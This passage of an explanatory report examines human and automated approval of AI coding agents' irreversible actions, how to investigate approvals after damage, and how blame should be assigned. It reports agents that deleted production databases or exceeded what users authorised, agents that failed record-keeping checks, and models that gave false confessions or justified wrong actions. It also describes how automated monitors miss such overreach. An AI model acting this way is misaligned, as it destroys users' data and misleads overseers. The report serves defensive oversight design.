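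Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. The YoloFS count excludes the final review before the commit. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, because it runs commands in a restricted area and asks for permission only when a command has to run outside it.

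Leaving all the review to the end may be a mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The reported results don't show whether people also caught more harmful changes.

#### What YoloFS cannot undo

YoloFS protects files on the computer where it runs. It can't recall a message, reverse a payment or restore something on another company's servers. The shop's volume and Grigorev's database were both in the cloud, so YoloFS wouldn't have saved either. Dropping an agent's changes also doesn't make a password it has read secret again, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads files outside the project. Once the user commits a deletion, only a backup can restore what was deleted.

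Developers of a competing system reported less favourable results in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which extended the hidden-damage test to 102 tasks. The agent undid changes in 66 of them, but 35.3% of all tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. This test also had no person to reject the held changes, so it measures only how well the agent corrected itself.

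On another 682 tasks, some of which could leak credentials, 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval step. YoloFS didn't help with leaks because, as Wu and colleagues explain, nobody can take back a credential after an agent has sent it. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that YoloFS made things worse.

### Decide which actions reach a person

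*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases. This list is too broad for a company that has already made most deletions recoverable. Agents delete temporary files all the time, and people who had to approve each deletion would get into the habit of clicking "allow". A better list describes effects, such as "deletes data that has no tested backup", "pays more than €500" or "sends a message to more than ten customers".

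Existing products sort requests in different ways, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some only let the user allow or deny an action. Cursor gives administrators four settings: allow, warn, require an extra check, or deny. Microsoft's Agent Framework can make the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. That is a poor rule for irreversible actions, because agents are often confident when they are wrong.

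#### A model of limited attention

Sending everything to a person seems cautious, but each request uses up some of her attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action in her first C reviews. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For review number n, the chance is

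1 if n ≤ C, and otherwise the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% of them at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. An AI model scored most of them for risk, simple rules scored the clearest cases, and every action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. In the table, the safest share is the proportion of actions sent to the reviewer at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

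| Reviews before attention falls (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from simulations in which Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so it is unsurprising that too many requests made the simulated reviewer less safe. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, who missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It also never recovers from fatigue, although a real person can take a break. A company therefore can't use the percentages to work out how many prompts its engineers can handle.

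The model is still useful for working out how accurate the sorting needs to be. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests during a shift. Twenty are irreversible, and four of those would do harm. A simulated reviewer with C = 25 catches all four if she receives only the 20 irreversible requests, but catches about 1.5 on average if she receives all 200 in random order. If the sorting wrongly withheld one of the four harmful requests, she would still catch the other three.

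Sorting actions by an AI's risk score worked badly on Turan's cases, which he had chosen to be hard. The system could send every dangerous action to the reviewer only by sending nearly all the safe ones too. People may not agree on the risks either. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and one judged 87 of the 125 actions safe while another judged only 45 safe. This possible disagreement is a good reason for a company to write down its list in advance instead of leaving each engineer to decide during an outage.

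### Compare a second approver, a delay and typed confirmation

A company can also require a second approver, typed confirmation or an enforced delay for its most serious approvals. No published experiments appear to have tested the first two on AI agents' proposals, and the evidence on delays is indirect.

A second approver could help a lot if the two people make different mistakes. If each approves 40% of harmful proposals independently, both approve only 16%. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve 40%. Two people who read the same prompt will probably make mostly the same mistakes, and each may read less carefully because the other is there. It is better to give them different jobs, so that one checks what is on the volume while the other checks the backup. Finding a second person at 2:40 in the morning takes time, so a company that requires one needs to have someone on call.

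An enforced delay keeps the "allow" button inactive for a set time, such as 15 seconds. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research on deliberate slowdowns, some of which made people rely less on AI. People skimmed when there was too little friction, but too much burdened them unnecessarily. That research isn't about approving irreversible actions, and an engineer might just wait out the 15 seconds. She would probably gain more if she had to give her own answer before seeing the agent's, as some people did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles.

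The delay can also come after the approval. Delayed deletion gives people days to change their minds, and an email system can hold an outgoing message for ten minutes. The approver can then return to the emergency while a mistake can still be reversed. This works only when the action can solve the problem before it takes full effect.

With typed confirmation, a person has to type something before the action goes ahead, usually the name of what they are about to delete. This should catch some slips, such as choosing the wrong item in a list. It would not have helped the shop's engineer, who would have typed "orders-archive-2" correctly without knowing what was on the volume. A more useful version might require the person to look up a fact that isn't in the prompt, such as the date of the latest backup.

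### Design the prompt

There is better evidence on what to include in the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues compared four designs over 960 decisions. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the conventional prompt to 32.5% with a full log and 24.2% with a statement of consequences. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the evidence supports giving people the facts much more strongly than it supports presenting them as a statement of consequences.

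Fuller prompts also had drawbacks. Participants took about 17 seconds longer to decide with the statement than with the conventional prompt, and they refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. They also found the log and the statement much more demanding, with workload scores of 44 and 43, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt. But they answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with the statement, compared with 57% with the conventional prompt.

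Ordinary work involves far fewer unsafe requests than the study did. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, replacing the conventional prompt with the statement would prevent about 31 harmful approvals over 10,000 requests. It would also cause about 580 more refusals of legitimate requests and take 47 more hours.

The added time is not worthwhile for routine file edits. But if a company uses the fuller prompt only for irreversible actions, and these make up 80 of the 10,000 requests (Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%), the extra reading takes less than 25 minutes in total.

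For the shop, a prompt along these lines might have contained the following:

> Company instruction: Never delete customer records.  
> Action: Delete the volume "orders-archive-2" in production.  
> Effect: All refund records from the past three years will be gone.  
> Other copies: None found in the backup store.  
> Last opened: Nine days ago, by the accounts department.

These facts have to come from records, not from the agent's own description. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the prompt quotes the user's restriction word for word, identifies the action from a program's record of what the agent does, and links each claim to the recorded events behind it. It also shows when a fact is missing. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on a confident but wrong statement, and recommend an experiment to measure how often reviewers notice such errors.

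The example also depends on earlier preparation, because a program can report "none found" only if the company has a list of its backups that the program can search.

### Three views on what to rely on

Designers disagree about whether people, automated reviewers or recovery should do most of the work. Each view has a good case behind it.

#### Keep human approval for irreversible actions

A human reviewer may know things that aren't in any log, such as why the accounts department keeps an old volume, and she can call someone who knows more. She can also weigh harm to customers or patients that nobody thought to include in the agent's instructions. If irreversible actions are as rare as Anthropic estimates, she has time to look at each one properly. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

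Studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan weaken this view. Many people in them approved harmful or unrequested actions even when the prompt described those actions clearly. Human approval deserves more trust when the company has given the reviewer better evidence and enough time than when it has only added an approval button.

#### Let an automated reviewer decide most requests

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it leaves fewer requests for people to review. Anthropic's auto mode lets through actions it treats as low-risk, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. An AI model checks the rest in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken reason can't influence it. When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason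 and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the feature in isolated environments. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

According to Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, the reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. By a rough calculation, the true rate plausibly lies between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

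In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, the reviewer took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

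The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic added the slower stage to reduce interruptions and accepted more misses. For irreversible actions, a company might prefer the quick filter alone. If 0.8% of requests are irreversible and the filter wrongly stops 8.5% of those, it interrupts the work about once in 1,500 requests. The real rate would probably be higher, because false alarms should be more common among actions that look dangerous.

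The reviewer did better in the later planted-command study, but Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. A person checking after the reviewer might not catch many of those, since the human testers caught hardly any.

An automated reviewer may do much better if it can see what a command does. Wu and colleagues built one called Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records the effects. An AI model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state.

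With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the 102 tasks with hidden damage. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 6.9%. They used other companies' AI models throughout, so these numbers don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

The reviewing model wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks when it had no record of the effects, and 1.0% when it had one. But a trial run is possible only when the effects stay inside the copy, so Caper can't try out a payment or the deletion of a cloud volume and then undo it.

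Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. It cut runs with harmful actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small AI model and from 58 to 7 for another, but each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. When some of the activity records were missing, the program blocked so much that only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded. They suggest sending such doubtful cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, so that human attention goes to cases where it can help.

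#### Rely chiefly on recovery

Recovery works even when nobody recognises the mistake in time. It protects against harmful actions that a person approved, that an agent took without asking, or that people carried out themselves by typing a command. It also reduces the pressure to make a perfect decision at 2:40 in the morning. A company can test a restore every night, but testing whether an engineer will notice a bad proposal during an outage is much harder.

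But recovery can't make a disclosed secret private again or undo giving a patient the wrong drug. It can also be too slow, as when a hospital loses its medication records for an hour. Companies find out that a backup doesn't work only when they try to restore from it, so a recovery plan that isn't tested regularly gives false reassurance.

For stored data, most of the effort should go into recovery, because both people and automated reviewers miss too many harmful actions, and keeping another copy is usually a small expense compared with losing the only one. Payments, messages and disclosures need approval from a person who has a full prompt and enough time to check it. Automated review is the best replacement for the routine prompts that wear people out, but its reported miss rate is too high for it to be the only protection against an irreversible loss.

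### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

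Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

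The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The National Law Review also lists credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

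Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the systems described so far. An agent that manages an online shop's storage isn't normally high-risk under the Act, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Hospital systems are more likely to be covered.

When a provider's system can take irreversible actions, the power to "reverse" an output means little unless somebody has arranged a way to recover. A stop button can't recall a payment that has already gone out. In those cases, effective oversight has to come before the action, when a person can still refuse it.

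## How to review an approval after the damage

A log entry such as "allowed, 02:41" proves only that somebody clicked a button. To find out whether the engineer who clicked it made a real decision, an investigator has to establish what the engineer could have known and done beforehand. The answer affects what should be fixed as well as who is to blame. If the engineer didn't have the facts, or had no workable way to refuse, training her to be more careful will achieve little.

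### Reconstruct the decision

In the online shop's case, the investigator needs the approval prompt exactly as it appeared on the engineer's screen. A template from the tool's documentation isn't enough, because a phone may have cut off the last two lines. The investigator also needs the agent's earlier messages if the engineer read in them that the volume was an "unused leftover".

The approver can't have spent longer on the request than the time between the prompt appearing and her click. If that was eleven seconds, she didn't have time to call the accounts department. A gap of ten minutes is much weaker evidence of how long she spent on it, since she may have been writing to her manager about something else while the prompt was open.

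Her previous approvals show what she had learned to expect. If she had already allowed 60 harmless requests that night, the 61st would have looked harmless too. If she had refused a similar deletion an hour earlier, the investigator should ask what changed her mind.

Some evidence exists, but the approver can't get to it. The accounts staff knew what was on the volume, but they were asleep. The engineer may have been able to open the list of files in two clicks, or may not have had permission to open it. The investigator should try the check from the same account and device, because a check that takes 30 seconds in the office could take 20 minutes at home.

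The engineer also needed a realistic way to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring human oversight proves nothing by itself, and that reviewers need the authority to decide freely and enough time to use it. If refusing would have kept the shop closed until morning, and the company had reprimanded the last engineer who prolonged an outage, she had little choice even though the "refuse" button worked.

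### Compare what she saw, what she approved and what ran

The proposal on the screen, the action the person approved and the action the system executed can all differ. Suppose an agent proposes paying a supplier €4,200. A manager corrects the amount to €2,400 and approves the payment, but the software sends €4,200 because it kept the old figure. An investigator who saw only the prompt and the bank statement would conclude that the manager had approved an overpayment. An investigator who also saw the corrected amount could tell that the software was at fault and that a more careful review by the manager wouldn't have prevented the error.

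*Bank-World* (2026), a set of test tasks for banking agents, includes mismatches of this kind. In 159 attempts across six tasks, agents carried out actions covered by an approval check. In 21 of those attempts (13%), the action did not match a prior approval, sometimes because the amount was wrong. The rate at a real bank could be very different.

Even when the command matches the approval word for word, its effect may depend on a separate file, as it did on the state file in Grigorev's case. An investigator needs a copy of that file as it was when the command ran. The approval system should save this evidence itself, because agents can't be trusted to keep it. The agent failed the checks on its conduct in 58 of the 574 *Bank-World* attempts in which it made an acceptable main decision, and some of those failures concerned preserving records.

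### Measure the approval process over time

A reconstruction explains one approval, but a company also needs to know whether its reviewers usually catch mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft led by the non-profit MLCommons, proposes measuring this from approval logs and tests. It sorts agents into tiers by how much they do on their own. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

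A bank can't claim T2 just because its software requires a click. If the logs consistently show reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. Their measures include the following:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Whether the reviewer had time to read the prompt or look elsewhere | Whether she used that time to check |
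| Rejection rate | Whether she ever refuses | Whether she refuses the right requests |
| Edit rate | Whether she engages with proposals enough to change them | Whether her changes improve them |
| Quality of sampled reviews | Whether she checked the facts that mattered | How she handles dangers too rare to appear in the sample |
| Planted errors caught | How often she notices mistakes that the company knows are mistakes | How often she would notice real ones, which may be harder to see |

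Planted errors are proposals that are wrong in some important way, which the system blocks before they take effect. They provide the most direct evidence of the five measures. A reviewer who knows her employer watches the first two measures can game them by waiting ten seconds before each click and refusing a harmless request now and then. The edit rate is useful for payments and customer letters, but nobody can edit a yes-or-no request to delete a volume.

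A high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, as *Just AI Governance* points out, so somebody has to read individual cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests recording four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, changed something that was right, or passed an unclear case to somebody else. It also recommends logging a reason for each decision. Without these distinctions, a company would count a needless refusal the same as a prevented disaster.

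Hsu and colleagues don't give thresholds for reflexive approval. Their open questions include which log patterns show careful review and whether tests with planted errors predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. An engineer who expects a reprimand for every planted error they miss might start refusing anything unfamiliar, which would prolong outages.

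### An invented audit

Suppose a company audits one engineer's eight-hour shift. She approved 400 ordinary requests and refused 2, and her median decision time was 3 seconds. She also approved 17 of the 20 errors the company had planted.

A median of 3 seconds means that at least half of her decisions took 3 seconds or less. At 240 words per minute, she could read about 12 words in that time, so for those requests she can't have checked anything outside the prompt. The other half could have taken much longer, so the median doesn't show how she handled any particular approval, including the one that did the damage.

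Her workload doesn't obviously explain the speed. With 422 requests in eight hours, she had an average of 68 seconds for each. The investigator should find out whether the requests came in bursts or whether she was doing another job at the same time.

Her rejection rate for ordinary requests was 0.5%, which reveals little about her judgement because nobody knows how many of those requests were harmful.

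The planted errors are more informative. She refused three of the 20, or 15%, about 30 times her rate for ordinary requests. If she had been refusing requests at random at the ordinary rate, her chance of stopping three or more would have been less than one in 7,000. So the claim that she read nothing is evidently wrong, but she wasn't reading well enough to stop most of the errors.

The 15% catch rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 tests. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a 95% range of about 5% to 36% for her true catch rate. That range is too wide to establish that she misses 85% of such errors, but even at 36% she would miss nearly two-thirds of them, so the company can safely conclude that it shouldn't rely on her approval alone.

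The company also couldn't rank her against a colleague who caught 6 of 20, because his range would be about 15% to 52%, which overlaps heavily with hers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports three AI models that made a certain mistake in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases, and does not rank them for the same reason. If the company ran 200 tests and reviewers caught 30, the range would narrow to about 11% to 21%. It would have to spread those tests over many shifts so that reviewers don't learn to expect them.

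The engineer may already have learned to expect planted errors, because about one request in 21 was planted. The range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that this shift was unusual, that the frequent errors kept her alert, or that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

### Judge the decision without the ending

An investigator knows the outcome, which the engineer didn't know when approving the action. After the loss, the word "orders" in the volume's name looks like an obvious warning, but at the time the volume may have been one of 40 with similar names.

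Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Psychologists have published more than 800 articles on it, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education*. Outcome bias, a related error, is judging a decision's quality by its result.

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested outcome bias in 62 doctors who supervise trainees in the Netherlands. Each supervisor read six invented cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without testing for another plausible one. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia and didn't consider a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that were identical except for the ending. In one the patient recovered, and in the other the patient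 got worse because the trainee had missed the other diagnosis. Every supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones.

The supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient got worse. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average grade for the same decision was a pass or a fail depending on luck. The trainee made an oversight in both versions, so criticism was fair but should have been equally severe.

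The supervisors apparently believed they were judging the reasoning, because about 97% of the points in their written feedback concerned the process and not the result. Writing that feedback and then scoring the trainee again made no significant difference, so telling investigators to "focus on the process" is unlikely to be enough.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians, also rated the same care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The outcome made no difference in the fourth, where the researchers had defined the care as excellent in advance. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the bias is smaller when the care is clearly good.

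The most reliable way to judge the decision fairly is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. They can read the record up to the moment the engineer approved the action, mixed with records of similar approvals that ended well, and say what they would have done. If everybody at the company has heard about the lost refund records, the reviewers have to come from outside. A company that already samples approvals every week will also have some ratings made before anyone knew the outcome. Reviewers should compare the engineer's actions with the checks the company required that night, not with those it introduced afterwards.

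### Treat an agent's confession as a lead

After an accident, people often ask the agent why it happened. When the founder of PocketOS did, the agent replied, "I guessed instead of verifying", according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The model wrote this reply the way it writes everything, by producing words that plausibly continue the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model cannot access the internal processes that generated its earlier output, so its explanation is unlikely to come from real introspection.

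A language model is likely to apologise when a user angrily asks it for an explanation. In the Replit case, the user had asked the agent to write an apology letter, as Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model*. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* shows that ChatGPT can apologise even for things it didn't do. In a new conversation, the post's author complained that ChatGPT had advised her to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained where its reasoning had gone wrong. It did the same for gardening advice it had never given.

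Some models confess falsely more often than others. In tests described in *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Triggers and Diagnostics* asked models to explain actions that were demonstrably wrong, and the models fluently justified 16 to 19 of 20. An investigator could therefore get a confession or a defence of the same deletion, depending on the question. Stated reasons can also change when behaviour doesn't. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), agents failed about equally often whether or not they received messages from other agents. But those that received messages cited the other agents' behaviour as the reason for 5% of their failures,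 while isolated agents never did.

An agent that admits its mistake perceptively won't necessarily do better next time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their authors' ages, then revealed the answers and asked for explanations. One model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. That model had been the least accurate and most confident of the six in the basic version of the test. Lee used only three texts, so the result illustrates the point but doesn't establish a general rate.

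Developers may be able to make confessions more useful. According to a report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, OpenAI has trained a model to describe how it did a task and admit to bad behaviour, and it does so most of the time. But an investigator looking at one accident can't tell from the text of the model's confession whether it is one of the exceptions.

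Reviewers can still use a confession to decide what to investigate. The PocketOS agent also wrote that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and the company can test that claim against the command log. The log doesn't show why the agent skipped the check. To investigate that, the company could restore the saved session in a test environment, make one change, such as adding a note about who owns the volume, and run both versions many times. If the agent proposes the deletion much less often with the note, the missing information probably contributed.

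People's explanations need checking as well. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes 1977 research by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match how they had chosen. The engineer may sincerely remember reading the whole prompt even though, according to the log, she had only three seconds to read it. But she can report facts that no log contains, such as a manager phoning her at that moment. The investigator should interview her early, before she reads the agent's account.

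### Who is responsible

Within hours of the founder's account, people disagreed about who was to blame for the damage at PocketOS. According to Computing, the founder blamed the cloud provider, Railway, more than the coding tool, because Railway accepted a destructive request without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. Others blamed PocketOS for giving an agent such critical work. In the Kiro case, Amazon blamed the user's access settings.

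A person who clicked "allow" can be blamed very quickly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this tendency after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had known about clogged filters for weeks and kept the reactor running.

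Rules can have the same effect. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft, even though the autopilot does much of the flying. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be judged to have failed. An approval prompt can create a similar situation, because the tool's maker can say that the user approved the action when prompted.

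Elish chose a few well-known accidents and relied largely on press coverage, so her article shows how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, the public blamed the software rather than the technicians. Those accidents became widely known almost two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. That is a good reason for a company not to name a culprit in the first days after an accident.

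One can reply to Elish that approvers must remain answerable, because the engineer was the last person who could have stopped the deletion. If nobody has to explain an approval, a company can treat its approval step as a formality, and the customers who lose their refund records have nobody to question. Elish partly agrees. She writes that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way, but she objects to blaming people without considering who controlled what.

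Both positions are compatible if being answerable means having to explain the decision, and blame then depends on how much each party could have done. For the shop, the following findings would increase each party's share:

| Party | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Engineer | She could have listed the volume's files in a minute and had no reason not to |
| Employer | It let one person on call delete the only copy of the records, and it punished long outages |
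| Maker of the agent | The prompt called the volume unused although the agent had never looked inside |
| Cloud provider | It erased the volume at once and offered no recovery period |

More than one of these can be true, and a finding against the employer doesn't clear the engineer. Legal liability is separate and depends on contracts and local law.

The planted-error tests can help determine how much of the problem is specific to her. If her colleagues catch most of the errors she misses under the same conditions, she may need training or different work. If they miss about as many as she does, dismissing her won't help, because her replacement would be just as likely to approve the deletion.
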